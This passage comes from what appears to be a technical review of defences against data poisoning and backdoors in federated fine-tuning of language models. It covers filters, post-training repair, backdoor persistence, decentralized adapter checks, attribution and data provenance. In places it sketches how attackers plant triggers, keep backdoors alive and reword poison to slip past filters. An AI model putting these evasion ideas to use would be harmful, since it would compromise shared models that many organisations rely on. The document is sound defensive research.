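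Zhao and colleagues tested that situation by varying the poison ratio between clients. When more than half of some clients' data was poisoned, the filter's recall was about 50% without the global centroid and close to 100% with it. The filter's precision was lower in these tests. On NQ, the scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

The method also worked on nine models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The attack success rate on FreebaseQA was zero for all of them, and recall was at least 94.8%. Precision varied more, and for the smallest model about 47% of the removed examples were clean. When the data contained no poison, filtering lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

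The extra work took just under 13 seconds, around 1% of the total training time, and removing examples shortened the training itself. But these datasets are tiny. If the 12 seconds for the first clustering is the time for one client, a client with 10,000 examples would need at least ten minutes at the same rate. That is still a small amount of computing for an organisation that can train a language model.

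A few of the figures don't agree. The text gives a recall of 99.08% for the split trigger on WebQA, but the table and the abstract give 92%. For Vicuna on FreebaseQA, one table gives an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 97.85 and another gives 100 for what appears to be the same run. Neither discrepancy affects the main result. A more important limitation is that Wu, Zhang and Liu worked on both GraCeFul and ProtegoFed, so the success of the two methods does not independently confirm that gradients reveal poisoned examples.

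### When the filter would keep the wrong examples

ProtegoFed assumes that the largest group of centroids comes from clean data. This is a much weaker assumption than Krum or FreqFed makes, since both fail once most clients have any effective amount of the same poison. A client sends a bad centroid only when poisoned examples form its largest cluster, so ten clients with 10% poison each would all send good ones.

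In one test, Zhao and colleagues gave 60% of the clients a poison ratio of 70%. The filter still found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11% without the server's help. But these clients were split evenly between two backdoors, each with its own trigger and target output. Their centroids presumably formed two groups, each with 30% of the clients, which left the other 40% as the largest group. If they had all had the same backdoor, they would have been the largest group, with 60%. Every client would then have used the global centroid to keep poisoned examples and discard good ones, which is worse than not filtering at all.

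This is unlikely among real organisations, since the same attacker would have to poison most of the data at most of them. Losing clean but unusual data seems a more practical problem. Suppose 85% of a company's examples are customer service chats and 15% are programming exercises. The two tasks probably produce quite different gradients, and the filter could easily discard the exercises as the smaller cluster. If clients have data in different languages, the global centroid would tend to represent the most common language, and a client with both English and Sindhi examples might lose the Sindhi ones.

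The experiments don't rule out the possibility that the filter removes good data when clients' tasks differ. Zhao and colleagues varied the poison between clients, but each run used a single set of questions, so the clean examples all had the same form. The loss of accuracy on clean data was small, but it may be larger with clients as varied as those in FedLLM-Bench. A test with no poison and several very different tasks would be easy to run and would measure how much good data the filter removes.

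Very small amounts of poison could also be hard to find. At a poison ratio of 1%, a client with 200 examples has only two poisoned ones, too few to form much of a cluster. Clients with more examples would have less trouble finding the poison.

### Poison without a fixed output

All the attacks in the main tests added the same sentence, which tells the user to click a link, to the end of an otherwise normal answer. GraCeFul's tests used the same kind of target output. A client could have found these examples much more simply by looking for a sentence that ends 20 of its 200 answers, but neither comparison includes such a search. The results therefore show that gradients can reveal an output repeated word for word, which is probably one of the easiest kinds of poison to find.

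Zhao and colleagues tried an attack designed to avoid the filter, in which one trigger led to four different outputs. The filter's recall fell to 62%, and the scores imply that only about 27% of the examples it removed were poisoned. But the attack rarely worked even without the filter, succeeding only 0.75% of the time. They take this as support for their theory that a backdoor has to be simple to work, and that a simple backdoor is easy to detect.

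One failed attack is weak evidence for such a general claim. A competent attacker could download the same public model, run the published filter on their own examples, and keep rewording them until they no longer formed a cluster. For instance, each poisoned answer might recommend the same company in different words. The scoring in these experiments requires an exact match with the expected output, so it isn't suited to measuring such an attack.

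Other harmful behaviour doesn't need a fixed output. The unaligned examples in Ye and colleagues' experiments had varied questions and answers, and they still made the model much less safe. Zhao and colleagues didn't test ProtegoFed on unaligned data or subtly false answers. Such examples may not form a separate cluster, because they have nothing as obvious in common as a repeated sentence. A false dosage in an otherwise normal medical answer would be especially difficult to detect, since it could pass all the filters described here.

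Gradients may still contain useful information about unaligned data. A client could try a probe like Tao and colleagues' on the gradients of single examples, but it would need to know in advance what kind of harm to look for. FedDetox's classifier has the same limitation, but it can draw on existing safety datasets. Clients could run it alongside ProtegoFed and FedDQC to cover more kinds of bad data, but they would also discard more good examples.

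### Malicious clients and what the centroids reveal

Besides skipping the filter, a malicious client can send a false centroid to mislead the other clients. Zhao and colleagues simulated malicious clients that did both and then sent updates trained on poisoned data. Even when 40% of the clients were malicious, the honest clients found more than 99% of their own poisoned examples, because the false centroids were still a minority.

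Filtering can't stop malicious clients from sending updates to the server, so Zhao and colleagues added FreqFed, which discards updates outside the largest group. They report that this combination removed the backdoor. Filtering by honest clients restores the clean majority that FreqFed needs, and FreqFed can then discard updates from clients that refuse to filter. However, the test used IID data, and FreqFed performed badly in Chen and colleagues' experiments with non-IID data. Using FreqFed also means giving up secure aggregation.

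The centroids also raise a privacy problem. Zhao and colleagues have clients send an average because other research has recovered training examples from single gradients, and they point out that the average doesn't correspond to any real example. Averaging gives some protection, but the cosine transform adds none, because the server can reverse it exactly and recover the average gradient of the client's largest cluster for one matrix.

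An average of 180 examples probably reveals little about any one of them, and an ordinary update already reveals something similar about the whole adapter. A small cluster is riskier. So is sending a second centroid after the data has changed. If a client adds one example to a cluster of n, and the centroid changes from c to c′, the server can calculate the new example's gradient:

g = (n + 1)c′ − nc

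If one value in the gradient averages 2.00 over 180 examples and 2.05 after one more is added, the new example's value is 181 × 2.05 − 180 × 2.00 = 11.05. This calculation works only if the server knows or guesses the size of the cluster and the other examples in it stay the same. ProtegoFed normally avoids this exposure because each client sends a centroid only once, and a client that joins late can use the existing global centroid. Clients that keep collecting data would have to choose between filtering the new examples with an old centroid and telling the server more about them.

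Secure aggregation can't hide the centroids, since the server needs each one separately to find the largest group. An operator could run this step inside a trusted execution environment and release only the global centroid. Clients could also refuse to send a centroid for a cluster below a certain size, but the clients with the least data most need the server's help.

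## The view that the finished model should be tested and repaired

The server can test and retrain the combined model before release, even if nobody can reliably judge the clients' data or updates. This doesn't require the clients to cooperate or most of them to have clean data. It also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined result.

The drawback is that clients receive the shared adapter every round, so they already hold unrepaired copies by the time the server repairs the finished model. If training resumes on the same data, the harm is likely to return and the server has to repair the model again.

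### Retraining on safe examples

Ye and colleagues proposed a repair of this kind after finding that robust aggregation couldn't stop clients that train on unaligned data. After the last round, the server trains the shared adapter on 1,000 examples of its own. Some pair a harmful request with a safe response, and the rest are ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't become less useful.

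The team compared three sources for these examples: an existing dataset, another language model, and the damaged model itself. In the last two cases, a model writes both the questions and the answers. When it answers a harmful question, the prompt includes a reminder that the question is dangerous and a request for a safe response.

The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge rated safe.

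| Honest data / harmful data | No attack | Attack, no repair | Repair: existing dataset | Repair: another model | Repair: model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M / BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M / generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat / BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| WildChat / generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

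Examples from another model worked best in every case, and they made the model safer than it would have been without an attack. The largest gain, almost 72 points, came in the experiment with LMSYS-Chat-1M and generated harmful data. The existing dataset helped much less.

The comparison slightly favours the generated repair data in the second and fourth rows, because Ye and colleagues used the same generated questions for the harmful and the safe examples. A real server wouldn't know which questions the malicious clients had used. But the gains were also large with BeaverTails, where the repair data had no such advantage.

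More surprisingly, the damaged model could repair itself. It had lost much of its tendency to refuse, but it could apparently still write a safe answer when reminded to. Self-repair would suit an operator that doesn't want to rely on an outside model, but the evidence for it is weaker. On the cruder test, which looks for fixed refusal phrases, the self-repaired models scored 7 to 28 points below the models that had not been attacked. Their answers may have discouraged harm without using the standard phrases, or MD-Judge's scores may have been too high.

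The cost in helpfulness also depended on the source. Scores on the first turn of MT-Bench, out of 10, changed as follows compared with the attacked model:

- With the existing dataset, they stayed about the same or rose by up to 0.31.
- With another model's examples, they barely changed for LMSYS-Chat-1M but fell by 0.21 and 0.27 for WildChat.
- With the model's own examples, they fell in all four experiments, by 0.07 to 0.41.

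These losses are small next to the gains in safety. However, neither test would show whether the repaired model refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous, a common side effect of safety training.

Ye and colleagues describe the repair as taking "a few" steps, but their main experiments used 500. The average client trained for only about 300, taking part in about 30 of the 100 rounds for 10 steps each. Shorter repairs also worked. With the model's own examples, even the least effective setting between 100 and 500 steps raised the safety score for WildChat and BeaverTails from 12% to 42%.

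After the repair, the choice of aggregation rule hardly affected safety. Models trained with FedAvg and with six robust rules all gave safe answers 82% to 88% of the time once they had been repaired with another model's examples. The repair also worked with 50 and 100 clients.

Repair can also help when nobody has attacked the model. For models trained only on WildChat, repair with another model's examples raised the share of safe answers from 43% to 75% but lowered the helpfulness score from 4.75 to 4.24. An operator whose clients use chat logs therefore has a reason to repair the finished model even if it doesn't suspect an attack.

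### Why backdoors are harder to repair

None of these experiments included a backdoor with a trigger. When a model has become unsafe in general, training it on safe answers to almost any set of harmful requests directly counteracts what it has learned.

A backdoor is much harder for the server to repair, because the marigold model already answers nearly all the repair examples correctly. If one ordinary question in 10,000 mentions marigolds, a set of 1,000 repair examples has only about a 10% chance of including one. The server could train on all the examples without correcting the greeting.

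The repair can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for both. If g_b is the gradient of the loss on backdoor examples and g_c is the gradient on clean ones, a small clean training step of size η changes the backdoor loss by roughly

−η (g_b · g_c)

Suppose an adapter has two parameters and the gradient of the backdoor loss is g_b = (0, 2). If the clean gradient is (3, 0), its dot product with g_b is zero, so the step doesn't change the backdoor loss. If the clean gradient is (3, −1), the dot product is −2, so a step with learning rate η = 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.02 and makes the backdoor slightly weaker. How much clean training helps therefore depends on this dot product, which the server can't compute without knowing the backdoor.

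Common triggers may be easier to remove than rare ones. Repair data will contain "Firstly" far more often than a meaningless string of letters, and each time, the model is trained on the trigger paired with a normal answer.

### Does clean training remove backdoors?

Further training usually weakens simple backdoors without removing them completely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied programming assistants that can run commands. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the assistant send private credentials to an outsider, and then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer would. They first ran 3,000 updates on clean examples of solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving new ones.

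| Model size | Attack success before clean training | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the repair came from the clean examples. In a second test, which put the trigger earlier in the conversation, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to have explained it. More training on the same clean examples didn't eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model either.

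Even a 7% success rate would matter for a command that leaks passwords, since an attacker can try repeatedly. It would matter less for an unwanted link at the end of an answer.

The results are also worse for backdoors designed to last. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further to make its backdoor more persistent, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after the clean examples and 76% after reinforcement learning. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found the same general pattern, in which ordinary backdoors often faded but one built to persist survived.

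Neither study involved federated training. In both, the attacker controlled the whole model before handing it over, whereas someone who adds text to a public dataset has much less control. But affected clients keep training on their poisoned examples until the last round, so the server's repair may be the shared adapter's first entirely clean training. Ye and colleagues' 500 steps would be a short repair compared with the 3,000 updates that left 7% to 20% of attacks working.

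### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A server operator who doesn't know the trigger can train the model to respond to a different, chosen trigger and then train it to ignore that one, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. For instance, the operator might teach the marigold model to add "Good morning!" whenever a question mentions a teapot, and then teach it to answer teapot questions normally.

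Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on a tool-using model with eight billion parameters. In 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases:

- about 19% of the original triggers now set off the new backdoor's action
- about 10% of the original backdoors partly survived
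- about 15% survived fully

The second step, unlearning the known backdoor, was more effective. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results. This happened more often when the training examples ignored the known trigger and simply carried on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they pointed out the trigger and declined the malicious action (14 of 18).

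This is the most promising result for an operator that has only the finished model. The redirected triggers suggest why it might work. The model seems to reuse part of what it learned about one trigger when it learns another, so changing its response to one can change its response to both. That would also fit the finding that an original backdoor never fully survived the planting step when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. An operator wouldn't know the original trigger's type, but it could plant several known backdoors of different types.

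Federated models could contain more than one unknown backdoor, because clients collect text from many places. Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once and found them harder to erase. Adding a known backdoor removed only 36% of them. Unlearning the known backdoor afterwards brought 19 of 21 below 5%, though one persisted. The team still found traces of the original trigger in one repaired model's internal activations, although the model no longer acted on it.

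The experiments have not shown that this works for a backdoor learned from poisoned examples scattered across many clients. The operator also could not directly confirm success without knowing the original trigger.

### Checking adapters without a server

Organisations can also train together without a central server. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 16 participants, or nodes. Each node trains a LoRA adapter, exchanges it with three neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. One malicious node poisons 15% or 30% of its data, depending on the dataset, to make models refuse any request containing a trigger.

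Without a defence, the attacker's honest neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average, even though they had never trained on a poisoned example. In one of the twelve runs, an honest node eventually refused all of them. For one model and dataset, the refusal rate barely changed for about ten rounds and then rose sharply, so an early test would have missed the problem.

One attacker out of 16 did far more damage here than one affected client out of ten in Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments. Averaging offers less protection in this arrangement. A node that averages four adapters gives the attacker's a weight of 1/4, whereas a server averaging all 16 equally would give it 1/16. That node then passes part of the backdoor on to its neighbours. The attacker in the main experiments also ignored every adapter it received, so its backdoor was never diluted. If local training had no effect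 on the backdoor, repeated averaging would eventually pull every honest node to the attacker's values.

The proposed defence, CHORUS, checks each neighbour's adapter before merging it, so it acts during training and doesn't repair a finished model. Unlike Krum and similar rules, it judges an adapter by how it behaves.

One check prompts the model with an example in which a question containing a random word is refused, then asks another question containing that word. A backdoored adapter is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even when the word isn't the attacker's trigger. Each node that received the adapter measures how often it refuses and shares the result, and the nodes reject the adapter if most of them measure a refusal rate above 25%.

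The other check looks for a phrase the adapter has memorised. A node collects phrases that keep appearing in the adapter's answers and measures how much it helps to show the adapter a phrase y beforehand:

movability = average of [log p(y | prompt showing y) − log p(y | prompt without y)], per token

A clean adapter assigns the attacker's refusal a low probability until it is shown the refusal, so its movability is high. A backdoored adapter's movability is low because it already assigns the refusal a high probability. In one case, the receiving node's own adapter scored 1.07 and the attacker's scored −0.08. The node rejects an adapter whose movability on any tested phrase is less than a tenth of the node's own.

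With both checks, the neighbours' refusal rate on triggered requests was at most 2.2%, about what it would have been if they had known who the attacker was. CHORUS caught the attacker in every round of the main experiments and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. Each check missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters when used alone. Exchanging scores and phrases added little traffic, but the whole process took three to four times as long as training without a defence.

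These are strong results for a narrow problem. Biswas and colleagues tested only backdoors that cause refusals, and the first check looks only for refusals. They also assume that each node's own adapter is clean and that most of its neighbours are honest. If every node had downloaded the same poisoned examples, the phrase check would fail, because a node ignores phrases that its own adapter has memorised. The refusal check might still work, but nodes would then reject all their neighbours and stop learning from each other.

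### Searching a finished model

Some methods for image classifiers reconstruct an unknown trigger by gradually adjusting a picture's pixels until the classifier changes its answer. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of three. A searcher also wouldn't know what output to look for, because a language model, unlike an image classifier, has no fixed list of answers.

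Biswas and colleagues tried two alternatives designed for language models. One, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, reconstructs triggers from pieces that the model leaks in its output. It needs only the finished model, so a server could run it after federated training. But in a test with a long trigger and 30% poison, which should have made leaks more likely, the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

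The other, by Merenciano and colleagues, trains a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from patterns in their weights. It detected the attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters, but missed all 22 cases in which the attacker averaged them into its own, although the backdoor still worked every time. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the classifier was detecting the lack of averaging. This is a bad sign for federated training, where the finished adapter is always an average. The server's operator could simulate clean and poisoned federations for better training examples, but would have to guess what kinds of backdoor to include.

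The refusal check from CHORUS could also run on a finished model, since it comes from ICLScan, a method by Pang and colleagues for inspecting one model at a time. However, its signal weakened during training. The attacker's adapter copied the refusal 93% of the time in round 3 but only 47% by round 24, probably because the example in the prompt has less effect on a model that has thoroughly memorised its trigger.

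The phrase check might be more useful to a server, which could compare the finished model with the model as it was before any client trained it. That original can't have learned the backdoor from the clients, even if all of them had the same poisoned data. The comparison would also flag harmless phrases, such as a standard disclaimer that several hospitals use, so somebody would have to read the list. It would catch only backdoors that repeat a phrase, so an attacker could avoid it by varying the wording.

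## The view that the origin of data should be recorded and traced

Filters, update screening and model tests rely on particular signs of poison, such as a repeated sentence or an unusual update, so an attacker who studies a check can write examples that pass it. Data provenance is the record of who produced an example, how it was collected and how it has changed since. With this record, a client can refuse examples from untrusted sources, limit how much any one person contributes, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad, without having to recognise the poisoned examples themselves.

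The best reason to keep records is probably that they make it possible to remove a bad source. Suppose a client's filters miss a medical answer with a false dosage, and a pharmacist notices it a year later. With a record of where the answer came from, the client can find the account that wrote it, see that the same account supplied 60 others, and ask the pharmacist to read those too, rather than only deleting the one answer. But the record doesn't prevent the original harm, and it is useful only once somebody notices a problem.

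### What each tool can establish

Where an example came from, whether it has changed since, and whether it is harmless are separate questions, and no record-keeping tool is enough to answer all three.

| Tool | Where did it come from? | Has it changed? | Is it harmless? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset documentation | Gives the publisher's account | No answer | Gives the publisher's account, if it checked |
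| Cryptographic hash | No answer | Detects any change since the publisher calculated the hash | No answer |
| Digital signature | Identifies who signed it, who may not have written it | Detects any change since signing | No answer |
| Contributor account | Links examples from the same account | No answer | No answer |
| Cap on each contributor's share | No answer | No answer | No answer, but limits the damage one account can do |

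Documenting the origin of data takes the least effort of these measures but is the easiest to get wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative found that the licences listed on popular hosting sites are often wrong, and a licence is much easier to check than the identities of thousands of contributors.

### Checking a downloaded dataset

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. With SHA-256, a common standard, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a code that starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the start to ef537f25.

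Suppose a publisher releases 20,000 gardening questions with answers and posts the file's hash, which starts with 4be1, on its own website. A client downloads the file from a hosting site, calculates its hash and compares it with the posted one. If the client's hash starts with 91c7, the file is not the one the publisher released, and the client should discard it. If the entire hash matches, the client has an exact copy.

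But suppose a volunteer had added 100 marigold examples before the publisher calculated the hash. The codes would still match, because the client would have an exact copy of a dataset with a poison ratio of 0.5%. The match proves that nobody has changed the file since the publisher calculated the hash, but it is no evidence that the examples are harmless.

The client also has to get the published hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because somebody who takes over a hosting account can replace both the file and the hash next to it. The publisher can guard against this by digitally signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the attacker can't forge it without the secret key. However, a careless publisher can still sign a dataset that nobody has read.

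If every client reported the hashes of the datasets it had downloaded, the server could also count, without reading any text, how many clients shared a source. It could then tell whether robust aggregation might still work if that source turned out to be poisoned. Clients would have to report the hash of the original download, since selecting or reformatting examples changes the hash. Reporting hashes would also reveal which public datasets the clients use, because anyone can calculate the hash of a public file. Competing companies might object to that, but hospitals probably wouldn't mind.

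### Contributor accounts and caps

If a client with n examples accepts at most c from each account, an attacker with a accounts can supply at most this share of its data:

a × c / n

If a dataset has 10,000 examples and each account can contribute at most 20, one account can supply 0.2% of the data and ten accounts can supply 2%. Zhao, Hu and Liu's attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when 2% of every client's data was poisoned. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. If that takes an email address and two minutes, a determined attacker can get around the cap, though it will still stop a careless volunteer.

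It is worth limiting what careless volunteers can add, since a single account made 3,684 unusable contributions to Aya. But a cap of 20 examples per contributor would leave only 20 each in Zulu and Sindhi, where one person wrote every example. A client might reasonably exempt contributors it can identify and keep the cap for everyone else.

Caps also need data that links examples to contributors, so they can't be used with LMSYS-Chat-1M. A client could cap the examples from each hashed IP address in WildChat, but an attacker can get around this by switching networks.

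### Tracing an answer to a client

When the finished model gives a bad answer, the operator will want to know which client's training caused it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores each client's contribution to every token the model generates.

The method uses the fact that FedAvg produces a weighted average of the clients' models. If client i has weight ρᵢ and its version of a linear layer is Wᵢ, the shared layer's output for an input h is

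W_shared h = ρ₁W₁h + ρ₂W₂h + … + ρ_K W_K h

The server can therefore put each client's version of a layer into the shared model, give it the same input, and record its output. Much of that output may be irrelevant to the token being traced, so the server also calculates a gradient, which measures how much each value in the layer's output affects how likely the model is to generate that token. The client's score is the dot product of its output and the gradient, summed over the chosen layers and all the tokens in the answer.

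Suppose a layer has two output values and three clients' versions produce (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9). If the gradient is (2, 0), only the first value matters for this token, and the clients score 1.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The softmax function converts these scores to 65%, 16% and 19%, so the method selects client 1. Adding up each client's output values would have selected client 3 instead.

To save time, Gill and colleagues examine only two layers in each of the model's last few blocks, where they expect task-specific knowledge to be concentrated. Tracing took about one to two seconds in their timing tests.

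The ProToken experiments used four small models, with 270 million to one billion parameters, and medical, financial, mathematical and programming data. Six clients trained for ten rounds on 2,048 examples each. Two of them had examples containing a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model refuse to answer, so any such refusal was known to come from those two. ProToken identified one of them as the source 98.62% of the time on average. Accuracy in individual measurements ranged from 40% to 100% and was lower in the first round or two, when the model had barely learned the backdoor. In a larger test with 55 clients, 25 of them with poisoned examples, accuracy was 92.00% for one model and 95.24% for another.

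Naming any one of the poisoned clients counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 33% with six clients and 45% with 55. ProToken did far better than that, but the test with 55 clients was easier than its size suggests. The gradient also seems essential, because without it accuracy for single layers averaged 35.71%. Gill and colleagues call this "non-trivial", but it is barely better than guessing. The main test used only five inputs per setup, so one wrong answer changes a result by 20 points.

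The method has some practical limits too:

- The percentages always add up to 100, so some client gets the highest score even if the behaviour was in the model before federated training. The tests covered only answers that the planted backdoor had caused.
- The equation is only approximate when the server averages LoRA's A and B matrices separately.
- The score leaves out the weight ρᵢ. This didn't matter with equal clients, but a small clinic with a badly poisoned model could score higher than a large hospital that changed the shared model more.
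- The server needs each client's own model, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

### Tracing further, from the client to the source

Suppose ProToken identifies the town hospital as a source of poisoned data. The operator could expel it, but if the hospital and the clinic had both added the same poisoned chat logs to their own notes, the clinic would keep supplying them. ProToken can't distinguish a client that wrote the poisoned data from one that downloaded it.

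The hospital itself could trace the problem further if it kept the following for each example:

- the source dataset, its version and its hash
- the contributor's ID, if the source provides one
- the original text, and any changes such as translation or splitting up a conversation
- the rounds in which the hospital trained on it

A client could search its examples for the bad output. If it found 14 matches, all from the same release of the chat logs, the server could ask the other clients whether they had downloaded a file with the same hash. The original text would show whether a user had asked for the odd behaviour earlier in the conversation. If the source has contributor IDs, clients might need to delete only one account's examples. Otherwise they may have to drop the whole source.

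Deleting the examples doesn't change an adapter already trained on them. The server could return to an adapter it saved before any client used the source, and repeat the later rounds without that source. Saving 100 adapters of the size used by Li and colleagues would take about 16 GB. Saving every client's adapter for ProToken would take around 400 GB with 25 clients. Storing that much is feasible, but somebody might try to reconstruct patient records from the saved adapters.

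### Trusted hardware

These records help only if clients keep them honestly, and a malicious client could train on a dataset other than the one it documents. Trusted hardware could verify what the client did.

A trusted execution environment protects a computation and can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running inside. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), recent systems extend this protection from the main processor to the GPU and encrypt the connection between them. If a client ran its filter and training inside such an environment, the server could use the attestation to confirm that the client had used the agreed software, which would prevent a malicious client from skipping the filter.

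A standard attestation identifies the software loaded at the start, but not the data the client gave it. The software therefore also has to hash the dataset and include the result in the signed statement. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that measures datasets and models in this way. The total overhead was at most 5.61% when training the small GPT-2 model on an NVIDIA H100. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek (2025) measured a similar throughput loss of 4% to 8% when running models, rather than training them, on the same type of GPU.

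Training therefore slows only modestly for clients that have such a GPU. Many small hospitals don't, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely inside an ordinary processor's secure area is often impractical. It proposes doing the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU and repeating a random sample of them in the secure area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach to fine-tuning. Training runs at full speed on ordinary hardware while the system records hashes of intermediate states, and a secure processor later recalculates selected parts.

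Spot checks work well against large-scale cheating. If each training step has a 5% chance of being checked, a client that cheats on one step escapes 95% of the time, but one that cheats on 60 steps escapes only about 5% of the time. A client that trained on a different dataset throughout would almost certainly get caught.

Trusted hardware still requires trust in its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from it by observing side effects such as timing.

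### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. It lets a verifier check that someone carried out a calculation correctly without seeing the private inputs. The client would prove that it had computed its update from a particular dataset, and the server would learn nothing else about the examples.

The client first has to commit to the dataset so that it can't switch to another one later. A common way to do this is with a Merkle tree. The client hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. It publishes the root before training. For a dataset of a million examples, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given example was part of it.

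Proving the training itself takes the most computation. According to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Training only an adapter reduces how much must be proved. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that covers every part of a LoRA training step and reports experiments with models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest in this group of papers.

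*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a federation would need. Its system commits to each example's source, licence and preprocessing, and proves that every LoRA step used eligible examples. It also enforces quotas by category, such as a maximum number of medical examples per pass through the data. A client could in principle treat each contributor as a category, which would let the server verify a cap on each contributor's examples.

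They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step. At that rate, proving the 300 or so steps of an average client in Ye and colleagues' safety experiments would take 1.4 to 2.6 hours. An organisation could accept that delay, but it would be impractical on a phone. The approximations that make the proof possible also raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. These figures need independent confirmation, and the paper's several paragraphs on gesture recognition and Wi-Fi sensing reduce confidence in it.

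Two cheaper systems prove less. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, skip the training steps and instead link a model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital regulator, has signed. They claim that generating a proof takes less than a second. The link is a number calculated from the change in the model's weights, ΔW, and a list of random-looking values v derived partly from the signed dataset's metadata:

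B = ΔW · v

If ΔW = (0.2, −0.1) and v = (3, 5), then B = 0.1. Somebody who trained on different data and got ΔW = (0.5, 0.4) could still calculate B = 3.5, because neither calculation uses the training examples. The proof shows that the committed weights are linked to the signed metadata, but whoever made the commitments could have paired that metadata with weights trained on other data. Namazi and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee, that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the dataset, but this step doesn't seem to support it.

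Liang and colleagues describe a way to prove how a finished model scores on a test. The model's owner commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the questions, so the owner can't train the model to answer those questions. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds, after a one-off commitment that took about two to three and a half minutes. At 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds. These times are sums of benchmarks for separate operations on artificial inputs, so a complete system could be slower. The method provides no evidence about training data, but it might be useful with secure aggregation, because clients could prove that their hidden models pass a safety test.

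Even a perfect proof of training would not solve the problem of affected clients. Suppose the clinic commits to its 1,000 examples, runs a filter that misses all 50 poisoned ones, and trains as agreed. Every proof would be valid, but the clinic's update would still poison the shared model. Proofs and trusted hardware are useful mainly against malicious clients.

### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most detailed official advice on these tools. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they published it on 22 May 2025. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

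The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database of data sources. Publishers should attach a hash to all raw data, and users should check it when they download the data and discard anything that doesn't match. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database.

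Most of these measures establish the data's origin and integrity. The guidance offers less assurance that the data is harmless. It advises organisations to look for anomalies and to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but that certification wouldn't cover poison that nobody has discovered. It calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. A small company that fine-tunes on downloaded chat logs would have much the same difficulty checking its data.

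Two of the recommendations fit federated training badly. For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. Agreement between clients is much weaker evidence, because ten clients may all have downloaded the same file. The agencies also treat federated learning as a privacy technique and recommend secure multi-party computation for training, which would hide the individual models that ProToken needs.

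### Legal duties when nobody sees all the data

The law mostly places duties on whoever offers the finished system, and in a federation that organisation may never see the training data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures covering how they collected their data and where it came from. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

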